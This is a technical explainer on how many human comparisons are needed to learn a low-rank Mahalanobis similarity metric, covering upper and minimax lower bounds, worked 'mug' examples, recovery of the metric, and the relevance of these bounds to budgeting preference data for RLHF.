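# How many comparisons a system needs to learn a human's preference metric: low-rank similarity learning as a model

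## What it means to learn a metric from comparisons

Metric learning is the part of machine learning that fits a measure of distance to data. Image search, product recommendation and face recognition all need a rule for how far apart two items are, and an off-the-shelf rule often doesn't match what people see. Bellet, Habrard and Sebban (2013), in *A Survey on Metric Learning for Feature Vectors and Structured Data*, date the field's real start to 2002, when researchers first posed the task as a convex optimisation problem, in which any locally best solution is also the best overall. The data are often human judgements. Jain, Mason and Nowak (2017), in *Learning Low-Dimensional Metrics*, cite educational psychologists who collected comparisons between pictures of molecules to find the few visual features that most influence beginning chemistry students. A student looks at one picture and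 picks which of two others is more like it. After many such answers, an algorithm searches for the distance measure that best fits them.

Before a computer can measure anything, it needs a description of each item as a list of p numbers, called a feature vector. For products in an online shop, Tatli, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Metric Learning in an RKHS*, suggest building the vector from the shop's metadata or taking it from a neural network already trained on images. A language model turns a prompt and a response together into one feature vector. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give its length for several models: 768 numbers for the small version of GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. So p can run into the thousands, and most of those numbers existed before anyone compared two responses.

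The simplest distance between two items adds up the squared differences, feature by feature. A metric matrix M generalises this. It is a symmetric p by p table of numbers that lets some features count for more than others and lets features count in combination. The squared distance between items x and y is

d(x, y) = (x − y)ᵀ M (x − y).

M must be positive semidefinite, which means that this number is never negative for any two items. Researchers call the result a Mahalanobis distance, a name taken from an older, narrower formula that corrects for correlations between features. If M is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, this number is the square of the ordinary straight-line distance.

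Any such M factors as LᵀL, where L has r rows and p columns and r is the rank of M. Multiplying a feature vector by L turns its p numbers into r new ones, each a weighted sum of the old. As Bellet and colleagues explain, the distance between two items under M is the ordinary distance between their new vectors. The rank is the number of independent directions in feature space that affect the distance, and M is low-rank when r is much smaller than p. Two items that differ only in the remaining directions are at distance zero from each other. A low-rank M can still use every feature, since each of the r directions can combine all p of them.

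The rank r of the matrix determines how many numbers the system has to learn. A symmetric matrix with p = 4,096 has about 8.4 million independent entries, but if r = 10, it has about 41,000 free parameters, roughly the r × p entries of L.

### Three mugs and two matrices

A small example with three mugs can be worked by hand. Each mug has two features, height and darkness of glaze, measured in arbitrary units relative to mug A, which is at (0, 0). Mug B is at (1, 3), a little taller and much darker. Mug C is at (2, 1), clearly taller and slightly darker. Is A more like B or C?

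Suppose that M is the identity matrix. The squared distance from A to B is 1² + 3² = 10, and from A to C it is 2² + 1² = 5, so the answer is C. Now suppose that M has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros everywhere else. This matrix has rank 1, with L = (1, 0), and glaze no longer affects the distance. The squared distance is now 1 from A to B and 4 from A to C, so the answer is B.

| Metric matrix M | Rank | A to B, squared | A to C, squared | "Is A more like B or C?" |
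|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (height and glaze count equally) | 2 | 10 | 5 | C |
| Top left entry 1, rest 0 (height only) | 1 | 1 | 4 | B |

The features are the same in both rows, so a person's answer is evidence about M. Let a be the entry of M that weights height, b the entry that weights glaze, and c the off-diagonal entry that links the two. The squared distances are a + 6c + 9b to mug B and 4a + 4c + b to mug C, so B is nearer exactly when 2c + 8b < 3a. One noiseless answer therefore eliminates every matrix on one side of a flat boundary in the space of possible matrices. A different trio of mugs gives a different boundary. No collection of noiseless answers can fix the overall scale of M, because multiplying every entry by ten doesn't change any answer.

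### Three kinds of question

The mug question is a triplet comparison: the person sees all three items and says whether A is more similar to B or to C. For a same/different label, the person sees only two items and says whether they are similar. Bellet and colleagues call these labels "must-link" and "cannot-link" in their survey. The labels often come from existing categories (two photographs of the same face count as similar) without anyone judging the pair directly. A same/different label depends on M and, unlike a triplet comparison, on a threshold between similar and different. With the threshold at a squared distance of 7, someone who judged by the identity matrix would call A and C similar and A and B different, while someone who judged by height alone would call both pairs similar.

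A preference comparison is the question "do you prefer B or C?" The matrix M alone is not enough to predict the answer, because there is no mug A to measure from. Tatli and colleagues note that one can treat the question as a triplet comparison in which the person's ideal point replaces the missing item. AI training usually assumes instead that a reward function gives each item a single score, often a weighted sum of its features, and that the person tends to choose the item with the higher score.

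People don't always give the same answer to the same comparison. The link function models this by turning a difference in distance, or in reward, into the probability of an answer. The most common choice is the logistic curve. If g is the squared distance from A to C minus the squared distance from A to B, the logistic link puts the probability of the answer "B" at 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ). When the two distances are equal, g is zero and both answers are equally likely. Under the height-only matrix g is 3, so the person says "B" about 95 times in 100. Under the identity matrix g is −5, so the person says "B" less than once in 100. When the link is known, the scale of M matters, because doubling the height-only matrix would raise the 95% to 99.8%. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives the counterpart for preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, which applies the same curve to the difference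 between two rewards.

### From answers to a count

Later work largely follows the setup used by Jain and colleagues. There are n items with known feature vectors. Their simulations use 200 items, which gives 3,940,200 different triplets. The researcher draws m triplets uniformly at random and collects one noisy, statistically independent answer to each. The algorithm then searches a class of allowed matrices for the one with the smallest average loss on the m answers. A loss is a penalty for a bad prediction. It can be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, or a smooth function that also penalises misplaced confidence.

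A learned matrix should predict answers to new triplets well. Its risk is its average loss on new triplets drawn from the same distribution, with new noisy answers. Even the true M has some risk. If the person judges mugs by height, the right prediction is "B", but it still fails about 5% of the time because the person's answers vary. Excess risk is the risk of the learned matrix minus the risk of the best matrix in the class, so it leaves out this unavoidable error. An algorithm that wrongly learned the identity matrix would predict "C" and fail about 95% of the time, about 90 percentage points more than necessary on that question. Averaging such gaps over all the triplets gives the excess risk.

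Sample complexity is the number of comparisons that brings the error below a chosen level, usually written ε, with high probability. A complete statement of it has two halves. Verma and Branson (2015), in *Sample Complexity of Learning Mahalanobis Distance Metrics*, supply both for same/different labels. Their upper bound is a promise: a number of labelled pairs proportional to p/ε² is enough. Their lower bound is a warning. For small ε they construct a distribution of items on which (p + 1)/(512ε²) pairs are too few. With p = 4,096 and ε = 0.01 that comes to about 80,000 pairs, and an algorithm that picks the best-fitting metric from so many pairs still misses the target with a probability of roughly one in 64 or more. (Verma and Branson cap how far L can stretch any vector, a convention under which p alone sets the count, so their figures do not compare directly with counts of r times p.)

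This lower bound covers algorithms that pick the metric with the best fit to the data. Might a cleverer method get by with less? The minimax rate settles that question, because it is the smallest worst-case error that any method at all can guarantee from m comparisons. In symbols, with R for risk and M̂ for the matrix that a method returns, it is

inf over methods, sup over M, of E[R(M̂)] − R(M).

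The minimax risk is the lowest worst-case average excess risk that any method can achieve. A method's worst case is the true matrix M for which its average excess risk is highest. If a practical algorithm attains the minimax rate, up to constants and slowly growing factors, no other method can improve on its worst case by much. A particular M may still be far easier than the worst one.

### Why the number of comparisons matters

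Developers of language models pay for human comparisons in bulk. In the standard procedure that Liu and colleagues describe, a developer first trains the model to imitate good answers, then fits a reward function to people's choices between pairs of responses, and finally adjusts the model to produce responses with high reward. Lambert, in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the cost of collecting the comparisons at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars and describes a contract of about $500,000 as a smaller one. He adds that comparisons work best when they concern the outputs of the current family of models, so a developer cannot just reuse old ones. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reports that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors who rate and critique sets of ChatGPT responses, and Anthropic, in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude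 Mythos 5.1, lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its paid crowd workers. Where another AI model can act as the judge, labels become cheap, as *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) points out, and the number of comparisons matters less. Where the judge has to be human, a formula for that number helps a developer estimate the budget. It also indicates when a developer has asked too few questions to trust the learned function, however well it fits the answers already collected.

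### The argument for carrying the theory over

The theory of low-rank metrics gives such a formula for similarity judgements. Applying it to human preferences requires roughly the following argument.

1. The person judges by one fixed Mahalanobis distance over features that the system already has. A single matrix M lies behind the answers, it stays the same from one question to the next, and nothing outside the p features affects the distance.

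2. M is low-rank. Only r directions in feature space affect the judgement, with r much smaller than p, so there are about r times p numbers to learn and not about p²/2.

3. Every item that enters the judgement is on view, the answers are independent, and the link function is known. Each answer is then a noisy reading of a quantity that the algorithm can write down in terms of M, as with the three mugs.

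4. All the answers come from one metric. If K people take part, they share the same M, and a thousand answers from a hundred people teach the algorithm as much about it as a thousand answers from one person.

5. Success means predicting comparisons drawn in the same way as the training comparisons. The yardstick is excess risk, an average over the same random draw that produced the training questions.

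Therefore roughly r times p comparisons are enough to learn what the person goes by, and far fewer are not.

"Roughly" means that the count ignores constants, logarithmic factors and the desired accuracy. "Far fewer are not" is a minimax claim, meaning that below that order of magnitude, every method fails on some matrix that the premises allow. With 4,096 features and a rank of 10, the argument gives a count on the order of 41,000 comparisons, before constants. Tatli and colleagues show that without any limit on rank, on the order of p² comparisons suffice, which is about 17 million here.

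## How many comparisons suffice to predict a low-rank metric's answers

Suppose all five premises hold, so that one low-rank matrix M underlies a set of independent answers. M has about r times p free parameters, which suggests, but does not prove, that about that many comparisons are enough to predict new answers. Jain and colleagues proved the first bound for triplet comparisons that shows how the number needed depends on p and r. Their theorem uses the sum of M's eigenvalues, and it yields r times p only under an assumption about how the items are spread through feature space.

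### The estimator

Take a question with head item x and candidates y and z. As before, let g be the squared distance from x to z minus the squared distance from x to y, so that a positive g favours the answer "y". It can be written as

g = trace(QM), where Q = (x − z)(x − z)ᵀ − (x − y)(x − y)ᵀ.

This trace is the sum of the products of matching entries of Q and M. In the mug example, Q has the rows (3, −1) and (−1, −8), so g = 3a − 2c − 8b. The matrix Q depends only on the items in the question, and g is linear in M.

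Because of linearity, the fitting problem is convex if the loss and the set of allowed matrices are both convex. The matrices of rank at most r do not form a convex set, since the average of two rank-1 matrices usually has rank 2. Jain and colleagues therefore limit the nuclear norm, which for a metric matrix is the sum of the eigenvalues. Their estimator M̂ is the matrix with the smallest average loss on the m answers among all positive semidefinite matrices with nuclear norm at most λ and no g larger than γ. Solutions under this limit tend to have few nonzero eigenvalues, but their rank need not be r.

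Scale the features so that the longest feature vector has length 1, and choose a loss with a slope of at most 1, such as the logistic loss. Let X be the p by n matrix with the items' feature vectors as columns. Let s = ‖XXᵀ‖/n, which is the items' average squared coordinate along whichever direction makes that average largest. Theorem 2.1 of the paper then states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

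excess risk ≤ 4√(140 λ² s log p / m) + 8λ log p / m + √(2γ² log(2/δ) / m).

(The printed theorem omits the λ that the proof produces in the middle term, but this hardly matters because the term shrinks so fast as m grows.) The rank does not appear in this formula, and p appears only inside a logarithm, so the rank and the rest of p's effect have to enter through λ and s.

### Why the bound holds

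The algorithm chose M̂ because it fits the collected answers at least as well as every other allowed matrix, including the one with the lowest true risk. M̂ can therefore do worse than that matrix on new questions only to the extent that the average loss on the sample differs from the true risk. The excess risk is thus at most twice the largest gap between sample loss and true risk over all the allowed matrices.

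This largest gap depends only slightly on which answers the system received. Changing one of the m answers changes the average loss by an amount of order γ/m, so by a standard inequality the gap stays close to its expected value. The last term of the bound accounts for the remaining variation.

The next step, symmetrisation, bounds the expected gap by a question about pure noise. Replace every answer with a fair coin flip εₜ, equal to +1 or −1. How closely could the best allowed matrix match the flips? The expected gap is at most

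(2/m) · E[ max over M of |Σ εₜ trace(QₜM)| ].

If some allowed matrix can match coin flips well, the algorithm can also fit the noise in real answers. The fit to the sample is a reliable guide to how well the matrix predicts new answers when no allowed matrix can match coin flips well.

The sum inside the formula equals trace(NM), where N = Σ εₜQₜ is a p by p matrix of noise. By norm duality, |trace(NM)| is at most the nuclear norm of M times the operator norm of N, which is the largest absolute value among N's eigenvalues. The M that fits the noise best, and so overfits most, has its whole eigenvalue sum λ on the one direction in which N is largest. This M has rank 1, so an extra limit on the rank would not change this step of the proof.

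The remaining step is to bound the size of N. Because the signs are random, the m terms largely cancel, and N grows like √m instead of m. The matrix Bernstein inequality, which extends a classical bound on sums of random numbers to sums of random matrices, bounds the expected operator norm by √(140 m s log p) + 2 log p. The logarithm comes from taking the largest of p directions. Applying the inequality requires a bound on the average of Q² over all triplets, and the paper's supplement shows that the operator norm of this average is at most 70s. Multiplying the bound on N by λ and by the factors 2 and 2/m from the earlier steps gives the first two terms of the theorem.

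### From the eigenvalue sum to r times p

The familiar count appears when the features are isotropic, meaning that the items vary equally in every direction. Jain and colleagues draw each item from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1/p per feature, so that feature vectors have length about 1. With more than about p log p items, s is then at most 5/p with high probability. Their true matrix has r equal eigenvalues of p/√r, a scale that keeps the average size of M's entries constant as p and r change. The eigenvalues add up to p√r, so λ = p√r and

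λ²s ≤ p²r · 5/p = 5rp.

Substituting this into the theorem gives

excess risk = O( √( rp (log p + log² n) / m ) ).

A number of comparisons proportional to rp/ε², up to logarithmic factors, is therefore enough for an excess risk of ε. One of the two factors of p in λ² cancels because the items spread evenly over p directions. If most of the variation among the items lies in a few directions, s can be far above 1/p, and the guarantee is weaker for the same λ.

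The paper's simulations agree with the formula on a small scale. With 200 Gaussian items, Jain and colleagues counted how many comparisons it took to bring the excess risk below a tenth of the best achievable risk, averaging over 20 runs. That number grew linearly as the rank rose from 1 to 10 with p fixed at 100, and as p rose from 10 to 100 with the rank fixed at 10. In a separate comparison, averaged over 20 trials, the nuclear-norm limit also outperformed a baseline that only required M to be positive semidefinite. These tests use isotropic features and an exactly low-rank M, as the corollary assumes, so they confirm the scaling but don't show how often real features and judgements meet those conditions.

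The corollary also covers only new questions about the same n items. Tatli and colleagues say that this restriction and the need for many more items than features limit its use. A shop that adds products every week would want a guarantee for items it has not yet seen. In their own theorem, every question uses freshly drawn items. For feature vectors of length at most 1, the theorem bounds the excess risk by a multiple of λ√(log m / m).

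If M has r eigenvalues equal to 1, then λ = r and the count is r², up to logarithms. With r = 10 that is 100, whatever p is. Much of the difference between this and 41,000 comes from the scale of M. With isotropic features and p = 4,096, the average squared distance between two items under such a matrix is 2r/p, or about 0.005. Under a logistic link every answer is then nearly a coin flip, and even a matrix of zeros has almost no excess risk. At the scale of the isotropic corollary, λ² is p²r, about 168 million, which is more than the roughly 17 million comparisons that suffice with no limit on rank. The bound depends on the length of the feature vectors but not on how evenly they spread, so it lacks the factor of 1/p. Simulations by Tatli and colleagues look more favourable. With noiseless answers and a nonlinear version of the metric, about 1,000 triplets gave 70% accuracy at rank 2 and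 about 5,000 did so at rank 10, an increase in line with r and well below r².

### The theorem's own constants

In the example with p = 4,096 and r = 10, low rank cuts the number of free parameters by a factor of about 200. To find how many comparisons the theorem requires, we can set a target excess risk of 0.1. This is moderately demanding, since guessing at random gives a logistic loss of log 2, or about 0.69.

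With λ²s = 5rp, the first term of the bound is 4√(700 rp log p / m). Setting it equal to 0.1 gives

m = 16 · 700 · 40,960 · 8.318 / 0.01 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹¹.

The last term adds a little. With 34,000 items, 95% confidence and the paper's generous cap of γ = 5r log n, the total is about 400 billion comparisons. A thousand people, each answering one question every ten seconds, day and night, would need about 127 years.

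Part of this comes from loose bounds in the proof. The constant 70 in the bound on Q² covers the case of only three items, and for large n the same calculation gives 14. The 5 in s ≤ 5/p likewise falls towards 1 when items far outnumber features. With both improvements, the count is still roughly 20 billion comparisons. The theorem is useful for comparing counts across ranks and numbers of features, but not for estimating how many answers to collect. Doubling the rank doubles the leading term of the count. At a fixed rank, going from the 768 features of the small GPT-2 to the 4,096 of LLaMA 7B multiplies that term by about 6.7.

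### Could far fewer be enough?

The argument for carrying the theory over also includes the claim that far fewer than r times p comparisons are not enough. Jain and colleagues prove a minimax lower bound (Theorem 2.3) and conclude that their upper bound cannot be improved in general, except by logarithmic factors. For some choice of features, λ, γ and m, every method has a worst-case excess risk of at least a constant times √(λ²s/m), which has the same form as the first term of the upper bound.

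The proof covers a narrow case in which λ = p and X is the identity matrix, so there are as many items as features and each item has its own feature. It uses a large collection of diagonal matrices, each with a quarter of its diagonal entries equal to 2 and the rest equal to 0. There are so many of these matrices, and their answers are so similar, that a small sample is not enough to identify which one produced the data. The sample size in the proof is proportional to p, and is fewer than 75 comparisons for the logistic link with p = 4,096.

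Order p, rather than r times p, is also the correct number of comparisons for that example. The hard matrices have rank p/4, so r times p would be about 4.2 million. But λ²s equals p, so by the upper bound, on the order of p log p comparisons suffice, about 34,000 before constants. The two bounds match over a norm ball, the set of all matrices whose norm is at most λ. They do not establish that r times p is optimal for every p, r and set of features, or even for the isotropic case.

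*Optimal Sample Complexity of Contrastive Learning* (Alon, Avdiukhin and colleagues, 2023) later gave a proof for exact rank. Contrastive learning trains a model to place similar items close together. The paper considers n items without features, each at an unknown position in r dimensions, which is the same problem as learning a rank-r matrix M when X is the identity and n = p. Up to logarithms, the number of triplets needed is of order min(nr, n²), divided by ε if some arrangement of the items explains every answer and by ε² if none does, as with noisy human answers. With p = 4,096, r = 10 and ε = 0.1, that comes to about 410,000 comparisons in the first case and 4.1 million in the second, before constants.

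Their upper bound comes from counting the possible patterns of answers. Each triplet's answer is the sign of a degree-two polynomial in the nr unknown coordinates, and a theorem from algebraic geometry shows that m such polynomials can produce at most (8em/nr)ⁿʳ patterns of signs. Once m exceeds about 7.4nr, this limit is smaller than 2ᵐ, the number of conceivable patterns. Some patterns are then impossible for any arrangement, so the class can no longer fit arbitrary noise. The same argument works with known features, because g is a degree-two polynomial in the rp entries of L. So if one can find the rank-r matrix with the fewest wrong predictions, order rp/ε² comparisons suffice for any features and any distribution of questions, including questions about new items.

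That last condition is demanding because the search is not convex. For the version without features, *Optimal VC Dimension of Contrastive Learning with Margin* (Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2026) reports that when answers contradict each other, no efficient algorithm can guarantee to satisfy noticeably more than half of the satisfiable triplets, the share that a random arrangement satisfies. This result assumes a standard conjecture in complexity theory. The nuclear-norm estimator avoids this search, but its guarantee depends on λ and s.

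The lower bound of Alon and colleagues holds for the worst distribution of questions, and many of the worst questions may be close calls. Arvanitakis and colleagues rule out close calls by requiring the farther candidate to be more than 1 + α times as far away as the nearer one. For α below 1, the VC dimension, the largest number of questions that the class can answer in every possible pattern, is then at most of order n/α². This bound doesn't depend on the rank, because projecting all the items onto a random line gets more than half of such questions right, by a small margin proportional to α, however many dimensions the items started with. But if coin flips determine the answers, no arrangement on a line can match them that well once there are many more than n/α² questions.

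A matching lower bound holds as long as α is at least 1/√r and 1/√n. With rank 10, a margin of 0.5 reduces the number of comparisons from order 10n to order 4n. This guarantee covers only clear-cut questions, though, and a person who compares pairs of good answers to the same prompt faces many near-ties.

### Same/different labels

Verma and Branson's count for same/different labels is p/ε² pairs, but they can replace p with a bound on the squared Frobenius norm of M, which is the sum of its squared eigenvalues. If r eigenvalues equal 1 and the rest are zero, that sum is r. With p = 4,096, r = 10 and ε = 0.01, the count falls from on the order of 41 million pairs to on the order of 100,000. Scale matters, as it does in the bound for fresh triplets. The saving is valuable when the r directions contain much of the variation among the items, because otherwise all distances are tiny.

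The developer does not know the right norm in advance, but Verma and Branson show that an algorithm can adapt to it by adding a penalty on the norm to the loss. They tested this on three small classification datasets with 4, 13 and 34 features, to which they added up to 500 dimensions of correlated noise. Without the extra regularisation, two popular metric learning algorithms became no better than plain straight-line distance as the noise grew. The regularised versions did much better, though one of them had a strong hint because it started from a rank-1 matrix that used only the most informative feature.

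If the goal is instead to classify items well after transforming them by L, with a classifier chosen to suit the transformation, the upper and lower bounds on the count both scale with dimension as p², up to logarithmic factors. Predicting whether two items are similar is easier than finding a transformation that serves an unspecified classifier.

Pairs formed from items with category labels are also not independent. A thousand labelled photographs yield 499,500 pairs, but each photograph appears in 999 of them. Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon (2018), in *A Probabilistic Theory of Supervised Similarity Learning for Pointwise ROC Curve Optimization*, prove that the error in this setting falls like one over the square root of the number of items, and faster if few pairs are ambiguous. In the general case, the effective sample size is therefore a thousand rather than half a million. They also show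 that randomly sampling about as many different-label pairs as there are items saves computation and preserves the general rate.

### When only a few features matter

A person might use only a few of the listed features, say k of them, like the judge who looks only at the height of mugs. M then has nonzero entries only in k rows and the matching k columns, so its rank is at most k. This extra structure would probably reduce the number of comparisons needed.

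Jain and colleagues tested this expectation by limiting the sum of the lengths of M's rows, known as the ℓ₁,₂ norm, instead of the nuclear norm. Each row is at least as long as its diagonal entry, and the diagonal entries of a metric matrix add up to the sum of its eigenvalues, which is its nuclear norm. The ℓ₁,₂ norm is therefore never smaller than the nuclear norm, so a limit of λ on it allows fewer matrices. Yet the lower bound in Theorem 2.3 for this smaller set matches the upper bound for the larger one, except for logarithms and constants, so the additional restriction gains almost nothing in the worst case.

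This is because the hard matrices in the proof are diagonal, and the two norms are equal for a diagonal matrix. A norm limit restricts the total size of the rows but not how many are nonzero, so with λ = p it admits matrices with a quarter of their rows nonzero, which is more than a thousand rows at p = 4,096. In the paper's simulations, the choice of norm had a modest practical effect. The ℓ₁,₂ limit did better when M had only r nonzero rows, the nuclear-norm limit did better when M was dense, and the two seemed to stay within a constant factor of each other.

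Limiting the number of rows directly gives a different result. Baldin and Berthet (2018), in *Optimal Link Prediction with Matrix Logistic Regression*, study networks in which each member has a feature vector and the observer sees, for m pairs of members, whether a link exists. The probability of a link between x and y is the logistic function of xᵀΘy, where Θ is an unknown symmetric matrix with rank at most r and nonzero entries in only k rows and columns. These yes-or-no data resemble same/different labels. Θ may have negative eigenvalues, however, so the model also allows for opposites that attract. The minimax rate for the prediction error is of order

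kr/m + (k/m) log(ep/k).

The first term comes from estimating the entries of a rank-r matrix on k features, and the second comes from finding which k features matter. With p = 4,096 and k = 50, identifying the right set takes at most about 390 bits, and each yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit.

The error in this formula falls like 1/m, whereas the bound for triplets falls like 1/√m. The logistic loss is roughly quadratic near its minimum, so a small error in the matrix raises the risk only in proportion to the square of that error. The proof for triplets bounds the largest gap over all allowed matrices at once and does not use this curvature. Baldin and Berthet's upper bound for prediction needs a fixed cap on xᵀΘy, which keeps the probabilities away from 0 and 1. Their lower bound also needs features that preserve the size of every k-by-k block, a condition that random features meet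 once m is above roughly k², up to logarithmic factors.

The method that attains the minimax rate has to compare possible sets of k features, which is impractical when k is 50 and there are 4,096 features. The Lasso, a convex method that penalises the sum of the absolute values of the entries, is a practical alternative with error of order k² log p / m. Baldin and Berthet show that, if a conjecture about hidden dense subgraphs is true, no polynomial-time algorithm can in general do better than order k²/m. An algorithm is polynomial-time if its running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size.

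The connection with subgraphs can be seen in a network where any two members are linked with probability one half, except that links are somewhat more likely within a hidden group of k members. In the model, this group corresponds to a rank-1 matrix Θ with one block of equal entries. An algorithm that estimated Θ with an error well below k²/m would reveal whether the group exists. According to the conjecture, no fast algorithm can detect the group when k is well below the square root of the number of members.

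The following orders of magnitude are for p = 4,096, r = 10 and k = 50. They leave out constants and the desired accuracy.

| What the learner assumes or uses | Formula | Order of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Any symmetric matrix | p(p + 1)/2 | 8,390,000 |
| Rank 10 | rp | 41,000 |
| Rank 10 and 50 features, Lasso | k² log p | 21,000 |
| Rank 10 and 50 features, conjectured limit for fast algorithms | k² | 2,500 |
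| Rank 10 and 50 features, unlimited computation | kr + k log(ep/k) | 770 |

The last two rows differ by a factor of about 3. At rank 1 the factor grows to about 8, because the minimax count drops to 320 while k² does not depend on the rank. The Lasso also benefits from sparsity only when few features matter. By these formulas, its count exceeds r times p once about 70 of the 4,096 features matter.

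## Recovering the metric itself, and choosing the questions

A learned matrix can predict answers well without being close to M. That may be enough for a shop that ranks products by similarity, but the educational psychologists with the molecule pictures need the entries of M to see which features students use. Statisticians use the term "identification" for recovering M itself, or recovering it up to scale when the scale cannot be known. Identification also matters to anyone who applies a learned metric to items unlike those in the training questions.

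### Two matrices with the same answers

Three new mugs are again described by height and darkness of glaze. Mug 1 is at (0, 0), mug 2 at (2, 0) and mug 3 at (1, √3), so they form an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2. One person judges by height alone, using a diagonal matrix M with diagonal entries 1 and 0. Another person also considers glaze, using a diagonal matrix M′ with diagonal entries 2 and 1. Mug 4, at (0, 3), is not yet in the data.

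| Squared distance | M (height only) | M′ (height and glaze) |
|---|---|---|
| Mug 1 to mug 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Mug 1 to mug 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Mug 2 to mug 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Mug 1 to mug 4 | 0 | 9 |

M′ is M plus the identity matrix, which adds 4 to every squared distance within the original trio. A triplet comparison depends only on the difference between two squared distances, so the 4 cancels. Under the logistic link, both people say about 95% of the time that mug 1 is more like mug 3 than like mug 2, and both are undecided about whether mug 3 is more like mug 1 or mug 2. Answers about these three mugs therefore cannot show which person gave them, however many are collected.

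Asked a new question, whether mug 1 is more like mug 2 or mug 4, the person who goes by height picks mug 4 about 98% of the time, and the other person picks mug 2 about 73% of the time. An algorithm that learned M′ when the true metric was M would have zero excess risk on the old questions but would still get this one wrong.

### How an eigenvalue restores the missing part

Jain, Jamieson and Nowak (2016), in *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding*, studied this ambiguity for items without known features. They proved that knowing every difference a triplet comparison can measure determines the squared distances up to a single constant added to all of them. They also showed how to recover that constant when the items lie in few dimensions, but not how fast the error shrinks. Theorem 2.7 of Jain and colleagues gives a rate and extends the result to a metric matrix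 over known features.

The proof first shows that a low excess risk means the learned differences between squared distances are close to the true ones. Call such a difference g, and let β be the smallest slope of the link function over the allowed range of g. If a learned matrix gets g wrong by some amount, its predicted probability is wrong by at least β times that amount. Under logarithmic loss, the excess risk is at least twice the average squared error in the probability, so it is at least 2β² times the average squared error in g.

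The next step is from differences to distances. Subtract the average feature vector from every item, which changes no distance, and let G = XᵀMX. This n by n matrix, called the Gram matrix, contains the same information as the full table of squared distances. Let V be the n by n matrix with 1 − 1/n on the diagonal and −1/n elsewhere. Adding σV to G adds 2σ to every squared distance, so we can write

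G = H + σV,

where the comparisons determine H and leave σ open. In mathematical terms, V spans the one-dimensional null space of the operator that turns a Gram matrix into triplet differences.

If the rank of M is low enough, H determines σ. For the three mugs, H has eigenvalues 1, 0 and −1, and the 0 comes only from the centring. Adding σV raises the other two by σ. If M has rank 1, G has only one nonzero eigenvalue, so one of these two must become zero and neither can become negative. Therefore σ must be 1, which gives back the height-only matrix. For the person who also looks at glaze, σ is 3, but this can't be determined from H. When M has rank r, −σ appears at least n − r − 1 times among the eigenvalues of H, so it is easy to spot when there are many items.

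The same repetition keeps the estimate stable. If the learned matrix M̂ has rank r̂, any error in σ appears at least n − r − r̂ − 1 times among the eigenvalues of the error in H, so it cannot be large when H is accurate. What remains is to get from G to M, which is possible if the feature vectors span all p dimensions. For isotropic features, the steps multiply out to approximately

‖M̂ − M‖²_F / p² ≤ (C / 4β²) × excess risk, with C = 1 + (n − 1)/(n − r − r̂ − 1).

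The left side is the average squared error of M's entries. Theorem 2.7 then replaces the excess risk with its upper bound from Theorem 2.1.

That upper bound falls like 1/√m. The typical error of an entry is the square root of the left side, so the bound on it falls only like the fourth root of 1/m, and halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons. The factor 1/β² can be a bigger problem. When items far outnumber the two ranks, C is close to 2, and the logistic link then makes C/4β² about 245 if no g exceeds 3 in size, or about 11,000 if the limit is 5. The factor grows because someone who already gives the same answer 99 times in 100 hardly changes that rate when the gap between the distances grows, so the answers contain little information about the size of the gap. Jain and colleagues note that β matters little when the differences are bounded, but the bound has to be small. With the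 cap used earlier for 34,000 items at rank 10, which is above 500, the factor has more than 450 digits. The theorem shows that recovery is possible and how the error scales, but it is no use for estimating how many comparisons to collect.

### What recovery depends on

Suppose we know only that the link is increasing and symmetric. For the first three mugs, we can then infer from the 95% and the 50% only that mugs 1 and 2 are the farthest apart and that mug 3 is equally far from both. Any diagonal matrix that gives more weight to height than to glaze fits. If the link is known, the weight on height must exceed the weight on glaze by exactly 1, and if the rank is also known, only the height-only matrix fits. More items narrow the range of matrices even when the link is unknown. Earlier work cited by Jain, Jamieson and Nowak shows that the order of the distances alone is enough in the limit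 of infinitely many items, but a fixed set of items usually leaves a region of matrices that fit.

Assuming a slightly wrong link seems to be better than assuming none. Alishahi, Little and Phillips (2023) prove in *Linear Distance Metric Learning with Noisy Labels* that same/different labels recover M and the threshold between similar and different if the loss matches the noise distribution. The labels only recover both divided by the noise level, because doubling a person's distances, threshold and noise would leave the labels unchanged. The paper's theory covers logistic, normal and Laplace noise, among others, and the paper reports that the method still worked well in experiments that assumed the wrong noise distribution.

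Their result needs no limit on rank, but it requires feature differences drawn from a continuous distribution and on the order of p² log p labels. With triplets, the eigenvalue trick fails for a full-rank M when there are few items, and someone who wrongly assumed rank 1 would turn M′ into the height-only matrix. But at most p + 1 points in p dimensions can all be equally far apart. Once there are p + 2 items whose features span the space, no change to M can add the same amount to every distance, and the ambiguity disappears. Jain and colleagues present low rank as a condition for recovery, yet their theorem formally allows a full-rank M if n is greater than 2p + 1, or at least 8,194 items for p = 4,096. A full-rank M still loses the saving in comparisons. In the isotropic case, the leading term of the count grows from order rp to order p², a factor of about 410 at rank 10.

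The spanning condition cannot be avoided in this way. If every mug in the data has the same glaze, no number of answers can determine the weight on glaze. Having very little variation in one direction also weakens the guarantee, because the bound contains the square of the items' smallest variance in any direction. If one direction has a hundredth of the variance of the others, the guarantee for M is 10,000 times weaker, even though predictions about items like those in the data may be almost as accurate.

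The usual estimator limits the nuclear norm, which can bias the learned matrix by shrinking its nonzero eigenvalues towards zero. This distorts M more than the order of the distances. Jain, Jamieson and Nowak correct the bias by keeping the top eigenvectors and refitting their weights to the answers. In simulations with 64 items in 2 and 8 dimensions, the corrected estimates were almost identical to those of a method given the true dimension from the start.

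### An informed teacher

All these bounds assume randomly chosen questions. Kumar (2025), in *The Complexity of Learning Sparse Superposed Features with Feedback*, asks how few comparisons are enough when an agent who already knows M picks them. The agent can invent items with any feature vectors and tells the learner which pairs of distances are equal. The learner then takes any metric matrix that fits these equalities, without preferring low rank.

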